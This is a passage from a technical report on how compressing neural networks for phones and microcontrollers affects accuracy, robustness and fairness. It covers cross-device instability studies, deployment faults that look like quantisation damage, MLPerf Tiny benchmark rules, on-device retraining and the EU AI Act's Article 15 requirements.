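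Two of the distillation repairs may conflict. Lukasik and colleagues protect weak classes by relying more on the true labels, but ordinary distillation from a robust teacher loses most of its robustness when those labels are given even a 5% weight. Robust distillation is less sensitive. With a robust Wide ResNet as the teacher, the same 5% weight lowered accuracy under attack from 50.4% to 46.3%. But a weak class might need a far larger weight, which could improve its ordinary accuracy while leaving it less protected from attack.

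Temperature looks like less of a problem, because one setting might suit both fairness and robustness. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found the fairest smile detectors at T = 10, and Goldblum and colleagues found that ordinary distillation gave about the same robustness at every temperature from 10 to 100. However, the two teams used different tasks, and nobody has measured both properties on the same student.

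## What deployed devices and surveys of practice show

Laboratory tests of compression usually feed stored pictures or recordings straight into the network. In a product, the input first passes through a lens or microphone and several software steps, which vary between devices. These variations can change more predictions than int8 conversion does, and their effects are easy to mistake for damage from compression.

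### One network, five phones

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The screen showed photographs of bottles, purses and backpacks, which the phones photographed from five angles. The team then ran the same MobileNetV2, a network with about 3.5 million weights, on every phone's pictures.

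The study calls a picture unstable if the network gets at least one version of it right and at least one wrong. The study also tested some possible causes of instability separately.

| What differed | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones, everything included | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Image-processing program (two compared) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
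| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | Not reported | 0.6% |

Each row is a separate experiment, so the lower figures are not shares of the first and can't be added up. The last row comes from a different set of five phones classifying stored pictures. Its 0.6% probably came from how two of the phones decoded JPEG files, because it disappeared when the team used PNG files instead.

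Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, and neither do most flips. Changing the file format moved accuracy by at most 1.3 points but made nearly a tenth of the pictures unstable. Int8 conversion can affect fewer pictures. When Rane converted ResNet-50, the classifications of about 2.8% of photographs changed between right and wrong, a fifth of the rate for the two image-processing programs. This comparison is rough because the networks and photographs were different.

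Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing explains most of the disagreement between phones, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they took raw files from the two phones that could supply them and processed both sets identically, instability fell by only 11.5%. The phones may already have partly processed the raw files, but sensors and lenses could also explain the remaining instability, and the team did not test those separately. Some of the disagreement is also noise, since two photographs taken a second apart by one untouched phone were classified as "water bottle" and "bubble".

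The network usually had low confidence in its answers on unstable pictures, which fits the margin argument. The remedy also resembles distillation. The team trained the network on pairs of pictures with the loss

L = error on the original picture + α × distance between the network's features for the two versions

where α sets how much consistency matters. Ordinary fine-tuning on one phone's photographs left 7.2% of pictures unstable between that phone and a second one. Training on matching photographs from both phones lowered this to 3.9%, and using only ten photographs per class from the second phone gave 4.2%. The abstract's figure of a 75% reduction seems to start from the original network's rate of roughly 15%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is 46%. Comparing features this way meant adding one layer to the network. A version that compares the predicted probabilities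 instead needs no extra layer, so it would suit a microcontroller better. It lowered instability from 6.6% to 4.5% using only artificially distorted copies of the first phone's photographs.

A manufacturer can put the same camera and software in every doorbell of one model, so their predictions should match more often than those of five brands of phone. But the training pictures probably came from other cameras, so all the doorbells may have the same mismatch between the training pictures and their own.

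### Faults that look like compression damage

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes engineers make when they move a network to a device, and reproduced common ones in image classifiers on two Pixel phones.

| Fault or change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different method of shrinking the picture | 1 to 3 points lost |
| Colour channels in the wrong order | 7 to 19 points lost |
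| Colour values in the wrong range | Up to about 20 points lost |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 points lost |
| Int8 conversion, run correctly | Within about 3 points either way |
| Int8 conversion with a faulty operation | Accuracy of 0% in some networks |

None of the first four faults involves compression, and mismatches of this kind can occur without an error message. If a network was trained on colour values from −1 to 1 and the software supplies values from 0 to 1, black gets the value that meant mid-grey in training. The network still recognises many pictures but makes more mistakes. Speech models have a similar problem when the software scales the spectrogram, the picture of sound that the network takes as input, differently than in training.

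The last row shows that rounding can get the blame for a programming error. MobileNetV2 worked at int8 with the slow reference version of the phone software and failed completely with the fast version that products use. Qiu and colleagues traced the failure by running the same picture through the phone and a trusted copy of the network, then calculating for each layer

normalised error = root-mean-square difference between the outputs / range of the outputs

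The error jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution. MobileNetV3 failed even with the reference version, and its error peaked at the average pooling layers. The MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter and person detector also use depthwise convolutions. Microcontrollers run different routines for these convolutions, so they may not have the same bug, but these failures are a good reason to test the converted network on the actual chip.

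Given these results, either rounding or faulty software could explain the collapses that some studies report after int8 conversion, such as EfficientNet-B2's fall to 11% accuracy. It's hard to know which without a layer-by-layer comparison.

### What the field measures

The standard benchmark, MLPerf Tiny, would miss many of these faults. Banbury and colleagues left preprocessing out of its original measurements, so a submission could pass even if the final product gave its network badly scaled audio.

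For each task, a submitter measures speed five times, for at least ten seconds each, and reports the median. The device then classifies every test input once to measure accuracy. Measuring energy is optional. In the closed division, submitters must keep the reference network and meet the minimum score. The open division allows other networks and retraining, and has no minimum score. It is also the only division where MLCommons permits pruning, the kind of compression with the worst record on uneven errors. Submitters there must still report accuracy on the same test set and document what they changed.

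The newer wake-word test is closer to real use. It plays 20 minutes of audio containing the word "Marvin" 50 times among music, speech and traffic, and counts a detection only if it comes within a second of the word. The results from MLCommons list a limit of eight misses, so a device can miss 16% of the wake words and still pass. Eight false alarms in 20 minutes is 24 an hour, which few people would tolerate at home, although most homes are quieter than the recording.

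Other benchmark rules define damage from optimisation as lost accuracy. EEMBC, an industry group that benchmarks embedded chips, requires the model used for an energy score to keep its accuracy or AUC within a set margin, to make sure that optimisation hasn't degraded the model.

In their survey of tiny deep learning, Somvanshi and colleagues list the lack of robust benchmarks as a critical gap. The metrics they name for their proposed framework are speed, memory use, model size and energy efficiency. Adding a subgroup score would need suitable test data more than new equipment, and Wake Vision already provides such data for person detection.

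### When the device keeps learning

In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) survey about 70 works on microcontrollers that continue training their networks after they leave the factory. They find a persistent gap between the benchmarks used to develop these methods and the conditions in which devices operate. Networks trained in advance on tidy datasets often do worse in the field, which is the main reason for retraining them there.

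The survey groups the works by how the data change. In some, conditions change once, when the device is installed, as when an owner teaches a keyword spotter a new wake word. In others, conditions keep changing, as with a pressure sensor whose readings shift with its surroundings, and the network should discard what is out of date. In a third group, new tasks arrive over time, such as new commands for a brain–machine interface, and the network has to learn them without forgetting the old ones.

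Retraining could help a user whose accent was rare in the original data. The main limit is working memory, which must hold the weights being trained, the activations and stored examples. In 32-bit form, even the keyword spotter's weights would not fit in a typical chip's working memory. An engineer could instead leave most of the network fixed in flash and train only the final layer, which takes about 3 kB.

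Getting correct labels is the other difficulty. If a device misclassifies "no" as "go" and nobody corrects it, it may train on the wrong label. Pavan and colleagues also note that nobody can validate such a system before it operates in the field. A factory test of the int8 network's robustness or fairness therefore covers only its initial state, and each unit can change differently after that.

### Why a field failure would be hard to trace

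Qiu and colleagues describe one industrial case. A large social media company, which they don't name, found that some well-trained networks stopped working on particular chips after quantisation. The company could see the problem because it had engineers examining its own app, and even then, according to Qiu and colleagues, tracking down such faults can take weeks or months. (No search of recall notices or incident databases for medical devices, wearables, audio products or cameras lies behind this account, so other cases may exist.)

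Makers learn much less about how a device performs in use if it sends back no data. Suppose int8 conversion raises a keyword spotter's miss rate for one group of users from 5% to 8%. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would go from one missed command a day to an average of 1.6. With no uncompressed version for comparison, that person would probably repeat the command or blame the noise in the room, and the maker would see at most a few more returns.

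To find the cause of a failure, an engineer needs the exact input that failed and has to run it on the device, through the same int8 network on a computer, and through the parent network. If only the parent gets it right, compression is the likely cause. If the int8 network gets it right on the computer but not on the device, the device's software is at fault. If all three get it wrong, the problem lies in the training or the input.

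Devices seldom store that input. Qiu and colleagues' logging tool needs about 4 MB of memory, several times what a typical microcontroller has. Its basic log takes 0.41 KB per picture, or about 35 MB a day at one picture a second. A product could store much less, such as a running count of low-confidence predictions. The monitors tested on corrupted inputs work on a similar principle. However, such a count would miss errors made with high confidence, and it would not show what caused the low-confidence predictions.

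Makers of privacy-minded products could still collect recordings from volunteers and run both the original and compressed networks on them. They would then find damage from compression without collecting data from every customer.

### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the maker measured it. Protection against attacks must include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". If a system keeps learning, its maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation.

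None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

Many microcontroller products will stay outside these rules. Under the amending regulation, AI used only for convenience or user assistance does not count as a safety component, which should exclude a voice-controlled thermostat. The high-risk requirements for machinery, including factory machinery, are due to move into the EU's machinery law by August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

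The duty in Article 15 applies to the AI system, and the system a customer buys contains the int8 network. The natural reading is that the declared accuracy must be the int8 network's, not its parent's. The same reasoning applies to robustness. However, Article 15 doesn't mention compression or explicitly require a separate test for a compressed network. It also sets no minimum scores and leaves the European Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

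It is less clear whether compressing a network after its official assessment requires a new one. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, says that a system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a change that may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Replacing a 32-bit network with a heavily pruned one could plausibly qualify, while a conversion that changes very few predictions might not. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such modifications.

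Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not require equal accuracy across groups. The Act deals with bias elsewhere, and the 2026 amendment removes one obstacle to testing for bias. Checking a person detector for ethnic bias can require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act already gave makers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. The amendment extends that exception to makers of other AI systems, such as video doorbells, where the data are strictly necessary.
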